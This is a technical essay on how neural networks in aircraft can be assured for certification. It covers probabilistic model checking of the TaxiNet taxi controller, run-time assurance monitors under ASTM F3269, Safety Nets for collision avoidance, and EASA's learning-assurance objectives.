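A network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line can misjudge one image without harm, because the controller corrects the deviation using the next image. Several errors in a row may put a wheel off the taxiway. Neither an error rate per image nor a proof about single outputs distinguishes the two cases. Supporters of probabilistic verification therefore model the whole loop of camera, network, controller and aircraft. They represent the network's errors as probabilities and calculate the chance that the aircraft reaches an unsafe state.

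The method suits camera-based functions because nobody has to define a runway in pixels. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replace both the camera and the network with a table of how often the network mistakes one position for another. The size of the table depends on the number of positions, not on the number of weights in the network.

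### A three-state example

A Markov chain consists of a set of states, a starting state, and the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step. The next state depends only on the present one. Suppose a network misjudges the aircraft's position in 1% of pictures, and one error takes a centred aircraft off-centre. From there, a correct estimate brings it back to the centre, but a second error takes it off the runway, where it stays.

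| Present state | Next: centred | Next: off-centre | Next: off the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Off-centre | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Off the runway | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Engineers write the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. For example,

P≤0.001 [ F≤100 off ]

means that the probability of leaving the runway at some point in the next 100 steps is at most 0.001. A probabilistic model checker, such as the widely used PRISM, works this out step by step. Let cₖ and dₖ be the probabilities of leaving the runway within k steps from the centred and off-centre states. Both are zero for k = 0, and then

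- cₖ = 0.99 cₖ₋₁ + 0.01 dₖ₋₁
- dₖ = 0.99 cₖ₋₁ + 0.01

This gives c₂ = 0.0001, c₃ = 0.000199 and eventually c₁₀₀ = 0.0098, so the system misses the requirement by a factor of ten. An error rate of 0.3% per picture would meet it. By the zero-failure rule, engineers could support that rate with about 1,000 independent pictures, whereas testing the requirement directly would take 3,000 full runs. The smaller test is enough only if the model is accurate, because the rest of the evidence comes from the model.

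Without a time limit, the checker has to solve the equations c = 0.99c + 0.01d and d = 0.99c + 0.01. The solution is c = d = 1, so the aircraft is certain to leave the runway eventually. Many tools approximate such solutions by repeating the step-by-step calculation until the values hardly change. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that this common stopping rule can give arbitrarily wrong results. In the example, a tool that stopped once no value changed by more than 0.001 would finish after two rounds and report 0.0001 instead of 1.

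Engineers may not know the probability of some conditions, such as a wet runway. A Markov decision process handles this by allowing several actions in a state, each with its own transition probabilities. A rule called a scheduler picks the action, and the checker finds the schedulers that give the lowest and highest probability of failure. If a wet surface raises an off-centre aircraft's chance of leaving the runway to 0.03 per step, the probability of leaving it within 100 steps is between 0.98% and 2.9%, regardless of when or how often the surface is wet.

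### Sampling runs instead of solving the model

A realistic model can have too many states to solve. Statistical model checking instead simulates random runs and counts how many meet the requirement. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs, and to within 0.001 about 1.8 million, whatever the size of the model. Engineers can also test only whether the probability exceeds a threshold. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) describes such tests, which separately limit the chances of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting the claim.

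Many of the tools give less confidence than they state. Budde and colleagues found that a number of them use textbook confidence intervals based on the normal distribution, which can be badly wrong for rare events. If the true failure probability is 0.001, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 runs contain no failure, and in that case the simplest textbook interval runs from zero to zero. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is based on the exact binomial distribution and always reaches its stated confidence.

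Sampling also has limits that better statistics won't remove. Each simulated run has to end, which makes requirements without a time limit hard to check, as *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (2016) points out. Random runs also can't find the worst scheduler. To support a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, engineers would need 30 million runs without a failure, while a solver calculates a small probability as easily as a large one. Solving the model is the better choice when it is small enough.

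### Estimating the error probabilities

The entries for the network come from a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network gives each answer for each true state. Păsăreanu and colleagues had 7,035 pictures in which the aircraft was heading straight along the taxiway. Their network classified 4,748 of them correctly, as heading straight, 2,139 as heading left and 148 as heading right, which gives probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021.

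Such estimates vary from one data set to the next, so a checker that treats them as exact gives a falsely precise answer. Using a confidence interval for each probability avoids this. The model becomes an interval Markov decision process, and the checker searches for the worst values inside the intervals as well as the worst scheduler. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows how confidence in the intervals determines confidence in the final result. If the final result should be wrong with probability at most α, and the perception model has n states, each interval may be wrong with probability at most α/n, which keeps the chance that any of them is wrong to at most α.

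The runway example has two states with an error probability to estimate, so each interval needs 97.5% confidence to give 95% confidence overall. If engineers see 100 errors in 10,000 pictures for each state, the interval for each error rate is about 0.79% to 1.25%, and the probability of leaving the runway within 100 steps lies between 0.6% and 1.5%. The relative uncertainty roughly doubles, from about a quarter in the error rate to about half in the result, because leaving the runway takes two errors.

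Cleaveland and colleagues tested the effect on a simulated car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle. They recorded 181,000 detection results in 500 approaches at constant speed and built several models from them. They then ran the braking system 500 times, and the car crashed in 330 of those runs. Models built from point estimates never gave a range that contained the observed safety probability, whatever the size of the states. Their own method did so every time. It widens each confidence interval further to account for how the detection rate changes with distance inside a state.

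### TaxiNet

The best-known aviation case is TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The 24-layer network takes a colour picture of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the distance into five 3.2-metre bands and the heading into three ranges. They estimated the confusion matrices from 11,108 pictures. The network chose the right distance band for 62% of these pictures and the right heading range for 70%. The aircraft had to stay within 8 metres of the line and point no more than 35° away from it.

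They published the full model, so a reader can follow one path by hand. The aircraft starts on the line, heading straight.

1. With probability 0.266, a wrong estimate makes the controller turn right. The aircraft moves one band to the right and now points right.
2. With probability 0.199, the controller then leaves the heading unchanged, and the aircraft moves into the outermost band.
3. With probability 0.172, the controller again leaves the heading unchanged, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

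The product is 0.0091, so about 0.9% of runs end this way within three steps. The same path has a probability of 0.4% when calculated with the probabilities for the 82% of pictures that pass a run-time check on the network's internal values. PRISM adds up the probabilities of all such paths over 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

Confidence intervals were much harder to compute. The tool that calculated them could not go beyond four steps in two hours. The calculation also left out every confusion that did not occur in the data. For example, the network classified none of 2,101 left-pointing pictures as pointing right, but by the zero-failure rule this only shows that such errors occur in less than about 0.14% of pictures.

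Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the same data into bright and dark pictures. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright ones and 54% of the dark ones. They built a Markov chain for each condition and calculated the chance of an error over two periods of 20 steps, assuming at least a 90% probability that the aircraft starts centred and straight:

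| Lighting in the two periods | Worst-case error probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Drawn afresh at every step | 0.307 |

The last row is the original approach, which pooled all the pictures. It describes no real taxi operation, because the light doesn't switch between day and night from one frame to the next. The pooled model makes the system look about ten times worse than it is in good light and hides that it is unusable in the dark. An applicant could use the split result to restrict the ODD to daylight, but a 3% chance of an excursion is still far too high for any aircraft.

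### Components that are random by design

The same models apply when the randomness is in the component itself. Take a policy that samples its actions, as many controllers trained by trial and error do. If it picks action a in state s with probability π(a|s), the aircraft moves from s to s′ with probability

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a|s) · P(s, a, s′)

and the decision process becomes an ordinary Markov chain. Suppose that in the off-centre state of the runway example, the policy steers back with probability 0.98 and holds its course with probability 0.02. Steering back fails in 1% of cases and holding course in 20%. The chance of leaving the runway from that state is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.0138, and over 100 steps from the centre it comes to 1.3%.

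Engineers can also prove a stronger claim that doesn't rely on the sampling probabilities. They let the scheduler choose any action that the policy might sample, and the checker calculates the result for the worst choice every time, which here is 18%. If a system meets its requirement under this assumption, it will meet it whichever actions the policy samples. A neural policy's action probabilities change with the input, but a network verifier can bound them over a range of inputs, and engineers can use these bounds as probability intervals in the model.

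A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, such as "sensor faulty" and "alarm on", with a table of probabilities for each. Although it describes uncertain events, it always calculates the same output from the same evidence. Suppose a sensor is faulty 1% of the time, and the alarm sounds for 95% of faulty sensors and 2% of healthy ones. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a fault is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0198), or 32%. If the number of possible readings is finite, engineers can prove a property such as "the reported probability of a fault exceeds 10% whenever the alarm sounds" by checking every combination. They can also calculate how uncertainty in the tables affects the result, although neither the proof nor this calculation shows that the tables are right. If the fault rate is only known to lie between 0.5% and 2%, the probability of a fault when the alarm sounds lies between 19%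 and 49%.

Bayesian neural networks behave randomly if they draw their weights from a distribution during operation. The model of the control loop then has to include how often the network draws new weights. If it draws them once per flight, the same error can occur in every frame, which is much less likely if it draws new weights for each frame.

### Errors that persist

Real errors cluster, but a Markov chain built from shuffled pictures treats them as independent. Suppose that in the runway example half of all errors recur in the next picture, while the overall error rate stays at 1%. The chance of a first error falls to 0.5% per step, but the chance that a second follows immediately rises to 50%. The chance of leaving the runway within 100 steps therefore rises from 0.98% to 22%. A confidence interval for the overall error rate doesn't capture this risk, because its range of 0.79% to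 1.25% is far below the 50% chance of an error right after another.

Evidence from driving suggests that this matters in practice. In the simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car following another vehicle avoided more collisions as its detection rate rose to about 75%, but higher rates brought no further improvement. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. *The missing link* (2021) gives an example where rain repeatedly shifts the apparent position of an oncoming car, and the automated vehicle misjudges the car's speed and turns across its path.

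Supporters reply that a Markov chain can represent persistent errors if its states include their cause. Engineers can add "glare" as a state that tends to last, or add the previous estimate, and measure the error rates from recorded sequences. The split by lighting does this for TaxiNet, and *The missing link* links single-frame errors to sequences separately for each condition. The reply is sound, but adding states loses much of the reduction in test data. Each added state needs its own pictures, and pictures from the same approach no longer count as independent. The 181,000 detection results in the braking study came from only 500 approaches, yet the intervals are calculated as if each result were an independent trial.

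Engineers can avoid the problem by giving up probabilities for the camera. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, trained a small network to generate the camera image for any position and any lighting within set limits. They then tried to prove the loop safe for every sequence of such images, including those in which bad light persists. For an emergency braking system with colour images, they settled over 80% of the starting conditions. For an older greyscale version with a different image generator, they settled all of them, while the best earlier verifier had left 38% unsettled. They also modelled the view from a taxiing aircraft, but only to compare the generated images with held-out camera images. The guarantee depends on how faithful the generated images are, as in earlier proofs over generated images.

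### How finely to divide the states

In the TaxiNet model, one wrong turn moves the aircraft 3.2 metres sideways in one step, whatever its speed. Watson and colleagues themselves advise taking the computed probabilities "with a grain of salt". Such a model is useful for ranking conditions and finding weak spots, but its probabilities aren't reliable enough to compare with a target such as 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

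Smaller states describe the motion better but leave fewer images for estimating each state's error rate, so the confidence intervals are wider. Larger states have narrower intervals, but the error rate varies more within each one, so engineers have to widen the intervals to cover that variation. Cleaveland and colleagues describe this trade-off and found that their safety ranges became very wide for large states. Their guarantee also assumes that the error rate within a state varies no more than a fitted curve predicts, and they have not proved this for real detectors.

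Bounds can also become useless over long operations. For TaxiNet, Watson and colleagues proved that the chance of an error over k periods of 20 steps, in any order of bright and dark, is at most 1 − (1 − 0.306)ᵏ, provided the starting position meets a condition they calculated. The bound is 52% after two periods and 97% after ten.

### When conditions change

All these results assume that the aircraft will meet the conditions in which engineers collected the pictures. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, try to measure how far a result still applies elsewhere. They proceed in three steps:

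1. Build an interval Markov decision process from data in the original environment.
2. Use a model checker to find the lowest probability of safe behaviour.
3. Collect data in the new environment, work out which error probabilities are plausible there, and calculate how likely they are to fall inside the original intervals.

The result is a nested statement, such as "with 70% confidence that the model still applies, the system is safe with probability at least 0.9".

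Their first test was a simulated vehicle that had to reach a waypoint within 100 steps, using noisy estimates of its position. They divided the area into 576 tiles, collected 200 estimates in each, and obtained a model with about 16,000 transitions. The guaranteed probability of success ranged from 0.69 to 0.84, depending on the starting point. For the comparison of environments, the model gave a range of 0.58 to 1, while the vehicle succeeded in all four sets of 1,000 runs. The bound was correct but far too conservative to support approval.

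The guarantee also depended heavily on tile size, rising from 0.036 with tiles one unit wide to 0.695 at 0.75 units and 0.9998 at 0.5 units. The main results also used 0.5-unit tiles and the same confidence setting but gave much lower figures, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The published algorithm divides the permitted 5% error among the possible estimates but not among the tiles, so it supports 95% confidence for each tile separately, not for all 576 together.

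The second test used a standard control problem in which a car must build momentum to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from noisy images. The model had 1,008 tiles and about 23,000 transitions. Peper and colleagues report a 0.9991 probability of reaching the top within 200 steps, but this is for a car that starts close to the top at or near full speed.

The check for new conditions gave a confidence of between 0.65 and 0.78 that the model still applied in the original environment, and zero in ten environments where the researchers had added a constant error to the estimates. But those errors were large enough to cut the success rate to between 3% and 51%, a drop that a few dozen ordinary runs would have revealed. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they couldn't tell whether the model should still apply, but an operator would most need the check when performance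 declines gradually.

The reported confidence is also the median over all tiles, so the model could be wrong in nearly half the tiles without lowering that figure. Using the minimum would be the safe choice, but tiles with little data make the minimum very low. Peper and colleagues suggest concentrating validation on the states that contribute most to the calculated result. For an aircraft, those would include the rarely visited states near the runway edge, where engineers have the fewest pictures.

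## The case for verifying a monitor instead of the network

A model of the control loop needs an error rate for the network in every state. Supporters of run-time assurance want a safety claim that doesn't depend on those rates. They leave the network unproved and add a monitor that checks during flight whether the aircraft is nearing danger. If it is, a switch hands control to a simpler backup. Engineers can write the monitor, the switch and the backup as conventional software, with requirements, traceable tests and formal proofs.

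*ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) traces the idea to the Simplex architecture of 1998, which Lui Sha, one of its inventors, later summed up as "using simplicity to control complexity". *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as a precedent. The 777 runs a complex controller alongside a second one based on the control laws of the older 747, and the second keeps the aircraft within the 747's flight envelope. In the ground-collision avoidance system Auto GCAS, the unverified part is the human pilot. Conventional software monitors the aircraft's position relative to the ground and takes over to avoid a crash.

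*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until engineers can prove properties of neural network controllers. Engineers can now do this for networks as small as those in ACAS Xu, but the argument still applies to vision networks. Developers can also retrain the network without redoing the monitor's proof, because that proof doesn't depend on the network's weights.

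### The parts that ASTM F3269 requires

The standards body ASTM International published F3269 in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and revised it in 2021. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) calls the unproved part the complex function and surrounds it with four assured ones:

- The input manager checks sensor data for consistency and passes on data that the other parts may trust.
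- The safety monitor continuously evaluates the behaviour of the aircraft, the complex function or both.
- The switch passes on one output, from either the complex function or a recovery function.
- The recovery function produces outputs meant to keep the aircraft in a safe state. A human may perform this role.

A monitor that watches only the aircraft can be very simple. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, describe a cargo aircraft from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) with a geofence, a boundary the aircraft must not cross. If the aircraft crosses it, the system ends the flight before the aircraft can reach a populated area. The monitor needs the aircraft's position and a map, regardless of which software is flying it.

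The applicant also has to show that, at every operating point, some monitor can detect misbehaviour and some recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the applicant has to develop it or prohibit operation there. The network may therefore operate only where both are available, even if it would work well elsewhere.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the permitted limit, because an aircraft still within that limit may already be unable to avoid an accident. How far inside the limit to set the trigger threshold depends on what the recovery function can do.

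Suppose a taxiing aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centre line, and the recovery function is braking to a halt. The aircraft moves at speed v and drifts away from the line at an angle θ. The system takes a time t to react, the brakes slow the aircraft at a rate a, and the measured position may be wrong by e. If the heading stays the same, the monitor must trigger at a distance from the line of

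10 − e − sin θ · (v·t + v²/2a)

The threshold is 5.9 metres for a speed of 10 m/s, an angle of 5°, a reaction time of one second, braking at 2 m/s² and a position error of up to 1 metre. At half the speed, it is 8.0 metres. A monitor that triggered only when the aircraft was 9 metres from the line would detect every excursion, but too late to prevent most of them.

In the general proof, S is the set of safe states, and R is the set of safe states from which the recovery function will always keep the aircraft in S. The monitor leaves the network in control only if every state the aircraft could reach before the next check, whatever the network does, lies in R. An aircraft that starts in R then stays in S, because at each check either the network keeps control and the aircraft remains in R until the next check, or the recovery function takes over from a state in R. The engineers have to prove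 that they have calculated R correctly and that the monitor applies the rule.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two approaches to getting this guarantee. The first is to verify the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic in advance. The second is to assume nothing about the backup controller and have the aircraft's computer simulate its response during flight. The computer keeps the latest trajectory it has found to be safe and can return to it at any time. The guarantee then depends on the simulation predicting the aircraft's motion accurately and finishing on time.

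If the monitor in the taxi example returned control as soon as the aircraft was back within 5.9 metres, the system might switch back and forth many times a minute. Nagarajan and colleagues warn of this problem, known as chattering. A lower threshold for returning control, such as 4 metres, would reduce it.

### The Collins taxi demonstration

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes how Collins Aerospace applied the 2017 standard to a network that finds the centre line in camera pictures and guides the steering of a taxiing aircraft. Three monitors estimate the distance from the line by other means:

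- The GPS monitor adds up velocity measurements. The system prefers this estimate.
- The vision monitor finds the line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor adds up acceleration measurements, starting from the best earlier estimate. It takes over when both of the others are unavailable.

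A monitor selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then predicts where the aircraft would stop and commands it to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and allows more time for the network's and monitors' estimates to improve, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

The engineers applied formal methods to the architecture and its decision logic. They wrote formal specifications for the monitor selector and the contingency manager, then generated both components and their proofs of correctness from those specifications. They also wrote contracts stating what each component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. A tool called AGREE checked these contracts against one another and against the requirements of the whole system. Another tool, Resolute, built the assurance argument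 from the same architecture model.

None of these proofs covers the network, and they hold only if each component satisfies its contract. If the GPS monitor reports an uncertainty of 1 metre when its estimate is off by 4 metres, the contingency manager can meet its specification and still stop the aircraft too late.

To provoke failures, the engineers trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. In a later demonstration, which Cofer presented in 2023, a collision-avoidance network and a conventional planner each generated a route. The run-time system predicted the paths of both aircraft, checked whether each route kept them far enough apart, and selected a route. The team also tried this with a deliberately defective network. These demonstrations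 show that the switching works in the chosen cases, but not how often a monitor would miss a failure in service.

### Safety Nets: correcting every known error

If a network has few inputs and engineers already have the right answer for each, they can find its errors before flight and store the corrections. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X. The reference policy is a table that gives the best advisory at every point of a grid of encounters. They proceeded as follows:

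1. Train networks to reproduce the table, using every grid point as training data.
2. Run the networks on every grid point and compare their advisories with the table.
3. Store each point where they differ, with the correct advisory, in an exception table.
4. In flight, round the situation to the nearest grid point. If it is in the exception table, use the stored advisory, and otherwise ask the network.

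The combined system agrees with the reference policy at every grid point, however poor the networks are, though worse networks require a longer exception table.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs per network | 3 | 4 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
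| Size of the exception tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Training time on a workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Time per advisory on its processor | 20 µs | 46 µs |

The collision-avoidance system needs only one advisory a second, so speed is not an obstacle. Christensen and colleagues compare the combined sizes with the 4 GiB or more that a table for ACAS X would need, and with the 512 MB of memory in a current flight management computer. The first comparison overstates the memory saved, because the ACAS X table covers far more situations. A plain table with one byte for each grid point would need no network and would be smaller than the Safety Nets, at 2.1 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. Christensen and colleagues estimate that better encoding would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, but the plain vertical table would also shrink, to 17 MiB,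 if it used half a byte for each grid point, which is enough to distinguish nine advisories.

Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full-scale grid for ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion states for each part of the problem. With 40 parts, as in the horizontal system, and the same share of errors, there would be 168 million exceptions. Even at 13 bytes each, their most compact figure for the horizontal system, these would take 2.2 GB. For the exceptions to fit into 512 MB, the networks would have to get about 99.92% of the states right. The published results are a sound demonstration of the method, but they don't yet show that it would save enough memory for a full-scale grid to fit on hardware with limited memory.

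The guarantee also applies only at grid points. Unlike the original table-based systems, the Safety Net does not interpolate between points. In the horizontal system, neighbouring bearings are 9° apart, so rounding can shift an intruder at 5,000 feet by nearly 400 feet. An earlier version from 2021 avoided this gap by dividing the inputs into 304,000 boxes and using formal verifiers to try to prove agreement throughout each one. It stored the boxes that the verifiers could not settle. However, that version covered only one value of the time to closest approach and one speed for each aircraft.

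Within these limits, the Safety Net answers EASA's request for generalisation bounds unusually well, because the gap on the grid is exactly zero. The method suits networks that compress an existing table or replace a slow calculation that has only a few inputs. It can't be used for the bearing-life estimator, which has too many inputs for a complete grid, or for a runway detector, which has no reference table. The Safety Net will also reproduce any mistake in the reference policy, such as handling encounters between three aircraft badly.

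### When one cause defeats both the network and the monitor

Suppose a network fails 10⁻⁴ times per flight hour and its monitor misses one failure in 1,000. If the misses are independent of what caused the failure, undetected failures occur at a rate of

10⁻⁴ × 0.001 = 10⁻⁷ per hour

which meets the usual target for hazardous failures. Now suppose that 5% of the network's failures have a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as low sun shining into a camera that both of them use. The rate becomes

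10⁻⁴ × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is about 50 times higher and meets only the target for major failures. Improving the monitor in other respects hardly helps, because the rate would still be 5 × 10⁻⁶ even if the monitor caught every failure that had no shared cause.

To show by test that it misses at most one network failure in 1,000, including misses from causes it shares with the network, the monitor must catch 3,000 failures without a miss, by the zero-failure rule. The network fails once in 10,000 hours, so collecting those failures would take 30 million hours, as long as testing the whole system directly to 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. Engineers can produce failures faster with defective networks, as the Collins team did, but those failures may have different causes from the ones in service. Most of the confidence in the monitor must therefore come from the design, for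 example from using sensors that the conditions behind network failures can't disturb. According to *GURU* (2026), the nuclear industry also relies on diverse designs to protect against software faults that identical copies share.

Engineers disagree about whether a monitor should have its own sensors. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a design with a separate sensing channel and reports a published criticism that the main system will surely have better sensors than the monitor. On the figures above, separate sensors are worth some loss of quality. A monitor that missed one failure in 100 but shared no causes of failure with the network would give 10⁻⁶ undetected failures per hour, a fifth of the rate for the more accurate monitor with the shared camera.

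Shared software can have the same effect. Fenn and colleagues point out that if the monitor receives the cleaned and rescaled image already prepared for the network, the preparation step needs the same assurance level as the monitor.

### Perception may have no simple check

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) excludes machine learning from the monitor's checks because it could make their behaviour unverifiable. This seriously restricts a monitor for a runway detector, because a conventional check has no definition of a runway to work from. In the 2020 talk, Cofer asked more generally whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

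Supporters answer that the monitor can check the network's output without interpreting the image. A landing system can compare the network's estimate of the aircraft's position with GPS and a runway database. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes a monitor for cars that compares distances from a laser scanner with those from a stereo camera. This approach works wherever a second source of information exists. But an operator may want the network specifically for landings without GPS or ground equipment, and the check is then unavailable when the aircraft depends most on the network. The monitor also can't use a runway database to detect that the network has missed a vehicle on the runway.

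Another way is to correct the network's output by a proved margin. Fenn and colleagues discuss a method from the car industry that enlarges the box a network draws around an object, so that the box is certain to contain the whole object. The margin depends on the overlap, which is the area that the true and predicted boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. If the overlap is at least τ, the object can extend beyond a predicted box of width w by at most

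w · (1/τ − 1)

on either side. For a box 40 pixels wide and an overlap of at least 0.8, this is 10 pixels. The proof assumes that the overlap seen in development also holds in operation. As τ approaches zero, the margin grows without limit, so no margin can make up for an object that the network missed altogether.

### Out-of-distribution detectors are statistical

Many monitors for vision networks check the input. An out-of-distribution detector looks for pictures that differ from the training data, because the network's test results may not apply to them. A common design records the activations in a late layer for all training pictures and raises an alarm when the activations for a new picture are more than a set distance from them.

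Engineers can control how often such a detector rejects ordinary pictures by setting the threshold on held-out data. They have no comparable way to guarantee how many unusual pictures it catches, because they can't draw a representative sample of conditions they didn't foresee. A detector that catches 99% of foggy pictures might catch none taken through a cracked lens. Fenn and colleagues note that many of these detectors are themselves machine-learned. They add that some inputs resemble the training data but still make the network fail, and that monitors for such inputs are hard to specify. A motorway that looks like a runway could be one of these inputs. The network's own uncertainty estimate is a weak substitute, since *GURU* cites evidence that such estimates get worse when the data shift, which is when an independent check is most needed.

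Statistical monitors can still be useful if the safety argument doesn't depend on them alone. In the Collins design, the detector lets the aircraft resume after a temporary slow or halt command, while the three position monitors estimate how far the aircraft is from the line. The run-time check for TaxiNet roughly halved the probability of one path off the taxiway, which helps but is far less than a reduction by a factor of 1,000. Engineers can also use a separate sensor to measure known problems such as darkness. That check is conventional and easy to verify, but it covers only the conditions engineers have listed.

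### False alarms carry risks of their own

A recovery manoeuvre usually carries some danger. For example, an aircraft that stops on a runway may block one that is landing. If a monitor raises a false alarm once in 100 flight hours, and one unnecessary recovery in 10,000 leads to a hazardous event, false alarms cause 10⁻⁶ such events per hour. That is ten times the rate of missed failures in the independent case above. With one network failure in 10,000 hours, about 99% of all recoveries would be unnecessary.

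Raising the trigger threshold reduces false alarms but leaves less room to recover. To avoid false alarms, Auto GCAS waits until after a pilot would normally have pulled up. Its automatic manoeuvre can still save the aircraft that late. When a person has to recover the aircraft, the alarm must come earlier. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that warns test pilots early enough to abort a manoeuvre, using simulated flights to calibrate the warnings. The calibration depends on how well the simulations match the aircraft, whose behaviour the test flights are meant to discover.

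### The network may still need an assurance level

The strongest economic argument for run-time assurance is that the network needs little or no conventional assurance. ASTM presents the method as an alternative or addition to design-time assurance for functions that have not been through the accepted process. But Nagarajan and colleagues state that the monitor, switch and recovery function need the assurance level that the monitored function would otherwise have required, so a DAL A function needs a DAL A backup.

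Authorities may not accept an unassured network inside that shell. According to Fenn and colleagues, current practice would still require DAL C for a network inside a DAL A architecture, and would allow this reduction from A to C only once in the whole design. The applicant would also have to show that the monitor detects every failure condition of the network in all operating conditions, and that no network failure can disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think separating the network from the monitor could meet the last requirement, but they doubt whether the rest is feasible for learned components.

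Supporters can point to progress at the lower level. Christensen and colleagues cite work that fitted a runway-sign classifier and other learned functions into conventional processes up to DAL C. Nagarajan and colleagues add that engineers need not treat the network as a black box and can claim partial credit for any assurance it has already received. But an applicant who has to reach DAL C still needs evidence about the network, and may have to produce some of it again if the network's weights change.

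## Whether evidence should come from the development process or from the finished model

Before choosing a tool, an applicant needs to know what evidence the authority will accept. EASA, the European authority, emphasises evidence of how developers collected the data, trained the model and checked each step. The FAA, the US authority, puts more weight on measurements of the finished model.

How much a tool's output counts toward approval depends on whether the authority judges the finished model or the development process. Suppose a verifier proves that a collision-avoidance network never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is near. An authority that judges the finished model can accept the proof regardless of the training data. Under EASA's guidance, the proof helps meet a few of more than 40 objectives, and the applicant must still document the data and the training.

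### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests at each level. In EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning, Issue 02 of March 2024, the V becomes a W because developers verify the model twice, once after training and again on the aircraft's hardware. EASA calls the added work learning assurance, meaning planned actions that give confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The main steps are these:

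1. Write the requirements for the constituent, including its ODD and the quality of the data.
2. Collect and label the data, and divide them into separate training, validation and test sets.
3. Choose the type of model and the training algorithm, and set acceptable levels of performance, stability and robustness.
4. Train the model, using the validation set to compare versions.
5. Verify the trained model with the test set.
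6. Convert it into the inference model and verify that on the target hardware.
7. Check that the verification of the data and the model was complete, then verify the constituent's requirements in the whole system.

Developers may repeat steps 2 to 5 many times. EASA does not yet accept constituents that go on learning in operation.

### What objectives LM-09 to LM-13 ask for

Five of EASA's objectives cover most of step 5:

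- **LM-09, performance.** The applicant measures the trained model's performance on the test set and passes the result to the safety assessment. If the measure differs from the one used for the generalisation bounds of LM-04, the applicant has to explain why.
- **LM-10, requirements.** The applicant tests the model against its requirements and checks that the test cases cover all of them.
- **LM-11, stability of the learning algorithm.** The applicant analyses how the result of training changes with replaced data points, added noise, wrong labels or different starting weights.
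- **LM-12, stability of the trained model.** The applicant verifies that the output stays steady under expected fluctuations, such as sensor noise, throughout the ODD.
- **LM-13, robustness of the trained model.** The applicant tests the model in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, on inputs unlike the training data, and on adversarial cases, which do not come from the requirements but may upset the model.

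Only LM-11 concerns the training procedure. Suppose developers train a runway detector 20 times with different starting weights, and 18 of the networks miss about 1% of runways while two miss 5%. The procedure is unreliable because the next retraining has roughly a one in ten chance of producing a poor network. But if developers install one of the 18 good networks in the aircraft, the two poor ones do not raise that network's miss rate.

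The other four objectives require examining the trained model itself, so EASA's approach already includes much of the evidence that the FAA wants. The two authorities are closer than the contrast between process and product suggests.

EASA lists formal methods under LM-13 as a promising means of compliance but says that, in the current state of research, they appear limited to local evaluations. It suggests using an optimiser, such as a mixed-integer programming tool, to search for adversarial inputs, which developers can then add to the data before retraining. Retraining produces a different function, so the applicant would have to repeat any earlier proofs and tests. The added inputs could also no longer serve as independent test cases.

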